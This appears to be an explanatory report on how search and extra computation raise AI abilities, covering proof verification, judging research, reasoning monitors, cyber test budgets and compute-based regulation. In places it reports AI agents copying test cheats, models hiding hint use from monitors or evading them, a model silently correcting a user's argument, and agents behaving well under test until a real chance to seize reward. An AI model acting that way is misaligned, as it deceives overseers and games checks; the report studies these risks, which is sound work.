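Agents can copy a cheat even when it isn't labeled or attributed to anyone. Vaid showed code that got past the faulty test to agents working alone, without saying where it came from, and the number that cheated rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Goals might spread in similar ways. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that if one copy of a model started pursuing an ambitious long-term goal, it might pass the goal to other copies through stored memory, shared text or continued training.

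An AI coding agent at a software company could easily break all of these conditions. It reads code that other agents wrote, saves notes for its next session, and may produce work that the model's developer later uses for training. If someone finds a cheat in the notes or the shared code, the company can delete it and restart the agents. If a model has already learned from the cheat, the developer may have to work out when that training began and go back to weights saved before then.

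## Whether people can check what search finds

A person who gets an answer from an AI system may want to know whether it is correct, whether it serves their purpose, and why it works. Knowing one of these does not tell them the others. GenProg's version of a sorting program passed every test by returning an empty list. It was useless, but anyone who read the code could see why it passed. Many results of AI search are correct and useful, but nobody can explain them.

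### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics has the most reliable verifiers. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. An author can use short commands, such as one that simplifies an equation, and Lean expands them into a complete chain of steps. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if each step follows, by fixed logical rules, from earlier steps, theorems it has already checked, or a few axioms. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", but Lean tracks the gaps, and anyone can list those that a theorem depends on.

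The kernel, the part of a proof assistant that checks proofs, applies the same rules to every proof, whether a mathematician wrote it or a program found it after a billion failed attempts.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a task on Ngo's list. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that, apart from some known exceptions, every point where the function equals zero lies on a single line in the complex plane. Alpöge posted a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

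Volunteers checked the 17 million lines of the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the volunteers applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted on November 12. Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Lean's kernel and several other checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

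Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. A kernel is a program, and an AI that tries enough proofs might find a flaw in it, just as evolved programs found flaws in their evaluators. A false proof that exploited the flaw would still have to pass checkers that other people had written separately. According to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude wrote one of the checkers, con-leche. If volunteers had used only con-leche, the same model would have supplied both the proof and the checker.

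### Whether the theorem is the one people meant

A proof checker can't tell whether a theorem means what its author intended. In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to this:

for every complex number *s*, if *ζ*(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

Without the first exception the statement would be false, because *ζ*(−2) = 0 and −2 is not on the line. The second exception is a precaution. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires functions to have values everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. That value isn't zero, so the exception makes no difference.

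KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that the statement was in Mathlib before the proof existed, so Alpöge couldn't have worded it to suit his proof. He did have to write his own statements for a generalised version of the hypothesis, which covers related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines the effect of removing or changing each condition. Changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" in two of the statements would make them false, because they would then include genuine zeros that lie off the line.

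An error like this wastes effort, but a sound checker will never accept a proof of a false statement. An error that makes the statement true and easy to prove is worse. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone formalises it as "for every such number *n*, there are numbers *p* and *q* that add up to *n*, and if *p* is prime, then *q* is prime". Choosing *p* = 1 always satisfies this, because 1 isn't prime. Lean would accept this very short proof, even though it doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

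*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of problems for AI provers, calls such errors misformalisations. They can arise when someone mistranslates a clear statement or fills in a vague one wrongly, or when the original text doesn't express what its author meant. The project regularly runs AI systems on its problems, and a suspicious solution can prompt people to revise the statement. Several attempts to formalise Erdős Problem 978 led to a refinement of the original problem.

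These errors matter more when an AI attempts many problems. Suppose a collection has 1,000 hard problems, but mistakes have made 20 of them easy. If an AI solves all 20 and 1% of the other 980, it has about 30 accepted proofs, two thirds of which don't solve the intended problem, even though the kernel has made no mistake. The same effect occurs with a faulty test suite. When correct programs are rare, many of the programs it accepts are wrong.

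Having an AI review the statements may not be enough. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents formalised results from the statistics behind machine learning. The AI reviewed its own work several times without catching three wrong statements. One used the area of a rectangle as an upper limit on the area under a curve, which can fail if the curve rises above the rectangle. When the agent couldn't complete the proofs, it kept proposing bigger rewrites. A person eventually showed that the statements were wrong by constructing counterexamples. The project now recommends having a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and rereading the statement when the AI can't fill a gap in the proof.

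The part people still have to read is fairly short. For Alpöge's release, it is about twenty lines and the definitions those lines rely on, instead of 17 million lines.

### A proof that nobody understands

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading 20 pages a day, a person would need 34 years to finish. The day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person for people to read, appeared online. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Readability and reliability are therefore separate advantages, and here the unreadable proof was far more reliable.

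Many mathematicians think a proof fails in its main purpose if nobody understands it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration that he and 24 other Fields Medal winners signed. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could damage mathematics.

When only people could solve famous problems, the number solved was a good proxy for human understanding, because a solution nearly always required a new idea that others could study, simplify and eventually teach. If AI companies use solved problems as a benchmark, the number of solutions can rise without a matching rise in understanding. This has the same structure as overoptimisation, with understanding as the true quality and solved problems as the proxy score.

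In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully understood, including some whose proofs no one person could absorb, and that building on checked machine proofs extends this practice. M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the aim, but says that universities and journals have long rewarded the number of results too, and that the declaration should have called on them to change.

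Not knowing why a theorem is true matters little for safety. If a proof establishes that, for every possible list, a program's output is in order and contains the same items as the input, engineers can rely on the program without understanding it. The second condition is necessary because an empty list counts as sorted, so a program that always returns one, as GenProg's did, would meet the first.

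Understanding matters more when only tests support a result. Suppose evolutionary search finds a rule for discarding cached tokens that scores well on a set of long documents. The rule may work because it identifies important passages, or because the test documents happen to have their key facts near the end. An engineer who knows the reason can predict whether the rule will work on legal contracts, while one who has only the score would need to test it on each new kind of document.

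A readable explanation alongside a formal proof could help, but the explanation can be wrong even when the proof checker accepts the proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives an example. A user gave ChatGPT-6 a true statement about a polynomial and a wrong argument for it, then asked the model to translate the argument into Lean. The model corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof.

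Suppose someone claims that all the roots of *x*³ − 5*x*² + 8*x* − 4 are positive because it equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* − 2). The claim is true, but the correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)². A model could prove the claim in Lean using the correct factorisation, and the user might then believe that Lean had accepted the original argument. To avoid this, *FaithSieve* (2026) checks proofs one step at a time. It treats Lean's acceptance as strong evidence for a step only if the formal version covers the same step and has the same meaning.

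### When only expert opinion is available

Many important questions, such as which AI safety research is worth doing, have no checker like Lean. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge the value of such research as experienced researchers do.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. A model has to choose the proposal the researchers preferred.

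The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match it 77% of the time, based on drawing one score for each proposal from a pair of researchers who had not taken part in the original discussion. For the 50 pairs of proposals where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

The evidence that even the best model has any skill at choosing between two proposals that answer the same research question is weak. Random guessing would do at least as well on 92 pairs about 4% of the time, and if ten models all guessed independently, the best of them would have roughly a one in three chance of reaching 60%. When the two proposals answered different research questions, however, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time. Baig and colleagues suspect that when both proposals answer the same question, models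 give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but they also scored close to chance. With so few pairs, a small advantage from their general ability could have gone unnoticed.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a similar contrast in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he says solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what a user wants. He adds that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, but it is consistent with the model having had much more practice on tasks with checkable answers.

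TASTE measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. If a model saw a flaw that all of them had missed, its better judgement would count as an error. Someone would have to carry out the proposed research to find out who was right, which could take months for each pair.

### What a search leaves to inspect

A search at least gives its user a candidate, the test it passed, and often a record of failed candidates. For some problems, this is enough to check the result. The kissing problem asks how many spheres of the same size can touch a central one without overlapping. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593 spheres in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record. If every sphere has radius 1, the centres of the outer spheres must be exactly 2 units from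 the centre of the central one and at least 2 units from each other. A computer can check all 175,528 pairs of outer centres in moments.

The check doesn't show why 593 spheres fit or whether another would. The program that found the arrangement may not help much either. Bäuerle and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's programs are often thousands of lines long, and the mathematicians in their study mostly examined score charts, pictures and the arrangements themselves instead of the code. They wanted to find any new mathematical idea and apply it elsewhere, but one couldn't tell whether a result came from a new strategy or from luck.

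Users could look for an explanation by tracing which earlier programs had led to a good one and seeing where the score had jumped. Some let an experiment continue after it had found a good answer, in case a simpler version appeared. An engineer can also delete parts of a winning program and rerun the tests to see what each part contributes to the score. None of these methods requires trusting a model's account of itself, but they take time and help only with the programs that someone chooses to study.

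### Whether a model's explanation is the real one

A language model learned to write explanations from human text, so its explanation of an answer may be quite different from the calculation that produced the answer. Being able to ask for an explanation therefore doesn't necessarily make a language model easier to check than a search program.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimates the sum, while another determines that its last digit is 5. Combining the two gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. That method also gives the right answer, but the model hadn't used it.

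Training can also make a model's written solutions harder to follow. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration, using school mathematics and models that are now old. When the researchers trained a model only to get correct answers, people checking its solutions in limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

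Kirchner and colleagues then trained a smaller model to judge whether solutions were correct. They rewarded the larger model for convincing the smaller one, either with correct solutions or with wrong ones. Over several rounds, the smaller model got better at detecting errors, and the larger one learned to write correct solutions that people could check more easily. However, accuracy improved only about half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. A developer who selects only for right answers, whether in training or in a search, therefore has a reason to accept less readable solutions.

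### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers can read a reasoning model's written working for mistakes or signs of cheating. This helps only if the working reflects how the model reached its answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that an expert favoured a particular answer. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers concluded that it had used the hint and checked whether it mentioned the hint in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to use the hint almost every time, but on most of these tasks they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases.

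However, these hints were very easy to use, since a model can copy an answer from the prompt without any written working. Some tasks are too hard to do without it. A standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it has to write something. If a task needs a thousand steps that each depend on the last, and the network has a hundred layers, some intermediate results will probably have to appear in the text.

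Experiments in 2025 supported this argument. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* repeated the experiment with hints that a model could use only by working through them. The model's reasoning then nearly always showed that it had used the hint. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) gave models harmful tasks that required written reasoning and tested whether they could hide what they were doing from a monitor. The models succeeded only with a lot of help, such as detailed human-written strategies or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

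A developer can therefore learn more from the reasoning behind a long and difficult cyberattack than from the reasoning behind a quick decision to flatter a user. This advantage may shrink as models become able to do harder tasks without writing anything down, and different designs could remove it. The small model that Cui and Ye tested in 2026 can change its answer while passing its internal state through the same layers, which leaves no text to read. A standard model can also write out the necessary calculations but omit its motive, as Højmark and colleagues found with reasoning about graders. If developers train a model to avoid reasoning that a monitor flags, its reasoning may also become less informative.

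Evolutionary search can hide a different part of the process, the reasoning behind each change. It divides a hard task into many small changes, and a language model may be able to make each one without much reasoning. Poudel and colleagues ran their search with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so when a program stopped discarding tokens, there was no written reasoning to explain the change. People could still find the missing code and test what it did.

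### How much the method helps a checker

If a verifier covers everything that matters, how an answer was found doesn't affect whether people can rely on it. The Riemann proof would be just as valid if Alpöge had found it by shuffling symbols. Similarly, people can check whether an arrangement of spheres fits without knowing how it was found. In these cases, checkers should spend their time on the verifier and the wording of the problem.

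Knowing how a program was produced is more useful when the verifier checks only part of what the program is meant to do. If the program came from a search, the checker should ask how many candidates the search tried, then run the winner on tests that weren't used to select it. If a reasoning model wrote the program in one attempt, and the task was hard enough to require written reasoning, the checker can also read that reasoning. A convincing explanation is a reason to test a particular prediction, such as that the program will also work on longer lists, but it can't replace the test.

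When a search relies on a judge's opinion to check its results, the judge's accuracy limits how much the search can achieve. Suppose the quality of research proposals follows a normal distribution, and a judge's scores combine true quality with random error. If the judge picks the better of two random proposals 60% of the time, the correlation between its scores and true quality is sin(0.1π), or 0.31. The proposal this judge picks from 100 will be, on average, 0.78 standard deviations better than the mean. A perfect judge would do better choosing from only three. A judge who is right 77% of the time would do about as well with 100 proposals as a perfect judge with 20. Real results would probably be worse, because TASTE includes only pairs with a clear difference in quality, and a judge's errors are rarely random.

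## How far more search can raise an ability

If there is a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, a model can fail a task almost every time and still be able to do it. Suppose each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. An assessor who ran it ten times would have a 99% chance of seeing only failures. When *p* is small, the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on *p* × *k*, so ten times as many attempts can make up for a success rate one-tenth as high.

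### Why real scores rise more slowly

The formula describes one problem, but a test contains many, and some are much harder than others. For example, a test might have five equal groups of problems. The model's chance of solving a problem on one attempt is 50% in the easiest group, then 5%, 0.5%, 0.05% and 0.005% in the others. Its average score on one attempt is 11%. The table compares this model with one that has an 11% chance on every problem.

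| Attempts per problem | Score if all problems are equally hard | Score if difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 10 | 69% | 29% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 49% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 69% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 88% |

When problems vary in difficulty, the early attempts solve the easy ones, and most of the later attempts go to problems the model has little chance of solving. Each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve roughly one more group of problems, which adds about 20 percentage points to the score. The score stops rising once the model has no chance at all of solving the problems that remain.

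### Recognising a success

One correct answer among a thousand is useful only if someone can pick it out. For many software tasks, a computer can do this. If a test takes a minute, one machine can check a thousand programs in 17 hours. Laboratory tests can take much longer. If a model proposes a thousand changes to an enzyme in the hope that one will make it break down plastic faster, and each takes three weeks to test, a laboratory that could run ten tests at a time would need almost six years. Automated equipment could test more at once, and a simulation could eliminate weak candidates first, but an inaccurate simulation might eliminate the one that works.

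Biology therefore limits blind search much more than software does, including search by someone with harmful aims. Where results are slow to check, a model's ability depends more on what it has learned and can get right in a few attempts.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps a model to know whether its answer is right. They let models submit up to 999 answers to each question in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects. They had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could solve by trying every option. Resubmitting raised the share of questions solved by 25 percentage points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they didn't.

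Even the smaller gain was measured leniently, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any submitted answer was right, including one the model later replaced. Counting only the first or last answer, which is closer to what a user would get, lowered the scores on most of their tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of difficult medical conversations, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

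Progress between models shows a similar divide. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that the same might not be true of tasks with no automatic check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests of public models in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the models were still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, but its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A thousand more designs might include a useful one, but METR's staff would have to read them all to find it.

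### Measured gains from larger budgets

An AI agent can use extra computation to make more attempts or to make one longer attempt in which it notices mistakes and tries something else. Researchers usually measure this computation in tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger budgets than most published tests allow. When an attempt grew too long for a model to process at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, from the usual budget to the largest one they tried. For HealthBench, which awards partial credit, the gain is in points on its own scale.

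| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain when told if answers are correct | Gain when not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
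| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The gains on the two software tests are small because their usual budgets are already large, and most of the benefit of search comes at smaller budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on these tests by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, yet a budget 600 times larger added almost nothing. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the researchers used only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

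Models do much better on cyber tasks when given larger token budgets. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular tested models on private sets of hacking problems. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, as in the example with varied difficulty. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. McFadyen and colleagues later found that all ten models they looked at were still improving on AISI's cyber tasks at 50 million tokens.

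AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The weights were the same in both cases. An assessor who used only the smaller budget would have underestimated the horizon by a factor of about seven.

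A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

With a budget of 50 million tokens, an average run on AISI's cyber tasks cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 per run, a task that a model completes once in a thousand attempts would cost $10,000 per success. That would be too expensive for routine work but might be acceptable to a criminal who needs to succeed only once. Very short runs have a high cost per success because few of them finish the task. Very long runs can also waste money because the agent may continue for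 hours after a mistake it can't recover from.

### Expensive at first, and growing after release

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, considered what would happen if AI companies got most of their progress from search during use. After training a model, a company can use the same chips to run copies of it, but if each copy needs 100 times as much computation, the company can run only a hundredth as many. The first system able to do a person's job might cost more than the person's wages. Researchers would then have time to study it, and governments could see it demonstrated, before it changed the economy.

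Ord also expected access to become less equal. Rich and poor users can get much the same answers from a model whose ability comes mostly from training, but when the ability comes from search, users who pay more get better answers, at least on tasks that benefit from longer reasoning. OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for its version with the most search.

AI safety researcher Ryan Kidd reached similar conclusions in *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. He was responding to a scenario in which a company trains the first human-level AI, then uses the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. If each copy needs a thousand times more computing power than expected, the company can run only several hundred thousand. Kidd thought this made a sudden takeover by a huge number of AI systems less likely. He also expected that terrorists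 who stole such a model would struggle to pay for much output, though a smaller model that relied on search would be easier to steal.

High running costs protect best against uses that need a lot of output. Someone who wants help with one dangerous task can spend the whole budget on it. Ord therefore warned in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that search could increase some risks from stolen or openly released models even if it made them less useful for ordinary work. His example was using 100,000 times the normal computation on a few important tasks. Methods at the time usually stopped producing better results long before that point, but he noted that companies were working to remove this limit.

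A model's abilities can therefore grow after release without new training. Users can run it for longer, wait for computing to get cheaper, or write better software to manage its attempts. An assessor may correctly judge in January that a model can't do something at an affordable price, yet the model may be able to do it in December with the same weights. This also complicates rules based only on how much computation went into training.

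The protection that high cost provides may not last long. Kidd noted that the cost of running models was falling about tenfold a year. At that rate, a result that costs 100 times too much would become affordable in two years.

Results from cyber tests suggest that access can also spread quickly. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that by August, the ability to break into a weakly defended company network without human help was no longer limited to a few closed models. Ord and Kidd may still be right that the strongest abilities will reach a few users first, but in this case other users got access within a few months.

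Cost still matters for longer projects. METR has proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which the technology site The Decoder describes as the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice below that budget, and the person above it.

The writer Gwern raised a different objection in a comment on Kidd's essay. He argued that search improves results immediately but soon stops helping, so a developer is better off training a new model on what the search found. If the original model is expensive to run, the developer then has a reason to keep it private and use it to produce training data. Outsiders might see only the later, cheaper model, and governments might miss the period in which Ord hoped they could study an expensive system.

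### Can a tested model preview its successor?

Extra search could also make AI development safer. Before training a new model, a developer could give the current one 100 times its usual computation and test it for dangerous abilities. If the current model still can't do something dangerous, the new one probably won't be able to do it with the usual amount of computation either. The developer would then discover new dangers gradually in a familiar model, instead of several at once in a new one.

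The quality of the preview depends partly on how much training the extra search can replace. Ord cites estimates that ten times more computation during use often helps about as much as three to ten times more computation in training. A hundredfold increase during use would then match a successor with 9 to 100 times the training computation, if the gains don't level off first. Ord's own rule of thumb gives about 25 times.

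Testing a model with extra search should preview its successor best when the developer trains the successor to reproduce what the older model finds by searching. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the game of Go, improved in this way, as AlphaZero did in chess. Testing the network with search therefore gave a good idea of how the next network would play without it, but only one round ahead. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in rounds of 25,000, or about 1,160 rounds. At the end, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Adding a hundred times more search to the first network, which began with random weights, could not have produced moves of that quality.

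Repeated attempts by an older language model can fail to preview a successor's ability for the same reason. Suppose the successor will complete a certain task half the time. If the older model completes it in 1% of attempts, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of including a success. If it completes the task once in a million attempts, that chance falls to 1 in 10,000, and the developer would need about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing a success. At $10 per attempt, that would cost about $7 million for a single task.

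Such large differences can come from small improvements. On a 32-step task where any mistake ruins the attempt, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds 52% of the time. One that gets each step right 70% of the time succeeds about once in 90,000 attempts, so a hundred attempts would almost certainly all fail.

The weaker model does much better if it can tell when a step has failed and retry it. With up to four tries per step, it completes the whole task 77% of the time, using at most four times as many steps. An assessor who wants a useful preview should therefore let the older model check and correct its work as it goes, rather than only rerunning it from the start. Where the model can't check a step until the end, as with a long laboratory procedure, even a very large budget may not help.

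In current tests, extra search couldn't take some models much further. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier than their successors, most of which were still gaining at the largest budget. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off within 100 million tokens, apparently because it couldn't do the remaining steps. Giving these older models more computation would probably have revealed little about what newer ones could do.

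AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a more recent example, a harder cyber test on a simulated network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted weaknesses. With their cyber safeguards off, both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

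These results don't show whether a hundred times more search with GPT-5.6 Sol would have given a warning. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row 60% of the time, but it would almost certainly succeed within a hundred. If its success rate were one in a million, all hundred attempts would almost certainly fail, and the developer would get no warning. To distinguish these cases, the developer would have to run the larger search, or look at how far the older model got before it failed and whether it got further with a larger budget.

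The developer also needs to recognise a dangerous success without causing harm. This is possible for hacking, since an agent can attack an isolated copy of a network. For a biological weapon, nobody could safely make and test the model's design, so the developer would have to rely on experts, who may miss an unfamiliar design that works.

A success by the older model is more informative than a failure. If the older model finds a dangerous result after a hundred attempts, its successor may well find it in a few, and the developer can prepare for that before training begins. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

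The comparison also assumes that people will use the successor on a normal budget. Some will give it 100 times the computation too, and newer models tend to gain more from a large budget than older ones. In AISI's cyber tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens added a little over 3 hours to one model's time horizon and about 12 hours to the horizon of the best models.

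## Whether risk assessments and limits should ignore the mechanism

The best models in AISI's cyber tests went from 2-hour tasks to 14-hour ones when given a larger token budget, so anyone who writes a rule for dangerous AI has to choose what to measure. The rule could depend on what a system can do with all the search a user might add, how much computation went into training it, or how its developers built it. In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about this choice.

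### Thresholds set by ability

In their 2025 safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all defined danger mainly by what a model could do. One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. One of OpenAI's was whether a model could automate cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model that needed thousands of attempts could cross either threshold, as long as someone could realistically make those attempts.

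The companies knew that a model tested without supporting software can look safer than it is. OpenAI planned to test models at their highest settings with the best supporting software available. It would treat the results as a lower bound on what the models could do, because users might later find better methods. Anthropic planned to allow for the tools, further training and expert prompts that a realistic attacker might have. Google DeepMind gave models supporting software in its tests.

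None of the three frameworks fixed the number of attempts or tokens that testers had to allow, so a company could follow its framework and still choose the budget that gives 2 hours instead of 14. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, doesn't give a number either. But companies that sign it agree to match what a realistic misuser could get out of the model, and it lists adjusting the computation used during a test as one way to do so. The right number depends on whom the assessor is worried about. At $10 a run, a criminal with $1,000 can make a hundred attempts and a government with $10 million can make a million.

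These documents take some account of the mechanism. Google DeepMind's framework has thresholds for models that can reason well enough to get around basic oversight. As a first safeguard, the company suggested monitoring the model's written reasoning, with further safeguards once a model can reason in ways people can't follow. The EU code includes a model's tendencies, such as resisting changes to its goals, among the sources of risk. In both cases, the mechanism affects how people control a system after they find that it is capable.

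### Thresholds set by training compute

Thorough testing is expensive, so lawmakers use training compute, measured in FLOP (the basic calculations a computer performs), to decide which models need attention. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though they can also designate smaller models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from a Chinese technology news outlet.

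Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that such laws largely assume that developers get more capable models by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Search weakens this assumption. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP whose user applies 10,000 times the usual computation to a task. By Ord's rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in search improves performance about as much as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7. This model would therefore perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is well above both legal thresholds, even though its actual training compute is far below them.

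Counting the computation spent on search toward the threshold would create another problem. The present rules apply to the trained model, but the amount of search depends on how each person uses it, so the same weights could be exempt for one customer and regulated for another. Ord considered a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but thought this would make the rules more complicated and less clear-cut.

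Better training methods weaken compute thresholds even when nobody adds search. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold would cover more of today's models, but it too would weaken as training methods keep improving.

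### Restricting agents by how they are built

In 2024, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues proposed in *Science* that governments prohibit sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They defined these agents as algorithms that produce plans and favor those they predict will do more for a goal over a long period.

They argued that nobody can safely test whether such an agent would take control of its own reward. A test that gives the agent a real opportunity to do so could itself cause a disaster. If the opportunity isn't real, a capable agent may notice and behave well until it gets a real one.

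A clean test result means little if a dangerous agent would usually recognise the test. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is dangerous, and that a dangerous agent would recognise 95% of tests and pass them. After the agent passes one test, that chance falls only to 9.5%. More tests of the same kind might add almost nothing, because an agent that recognised the first would probably recognise the others.

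Cohen and colleagues' definition covers both a program that searches through long-term plans and a network that learned to plan through reinforcement learning. It excludes a model that has only learned to imitate human text. The ban would apply only to agents above some level of capability.

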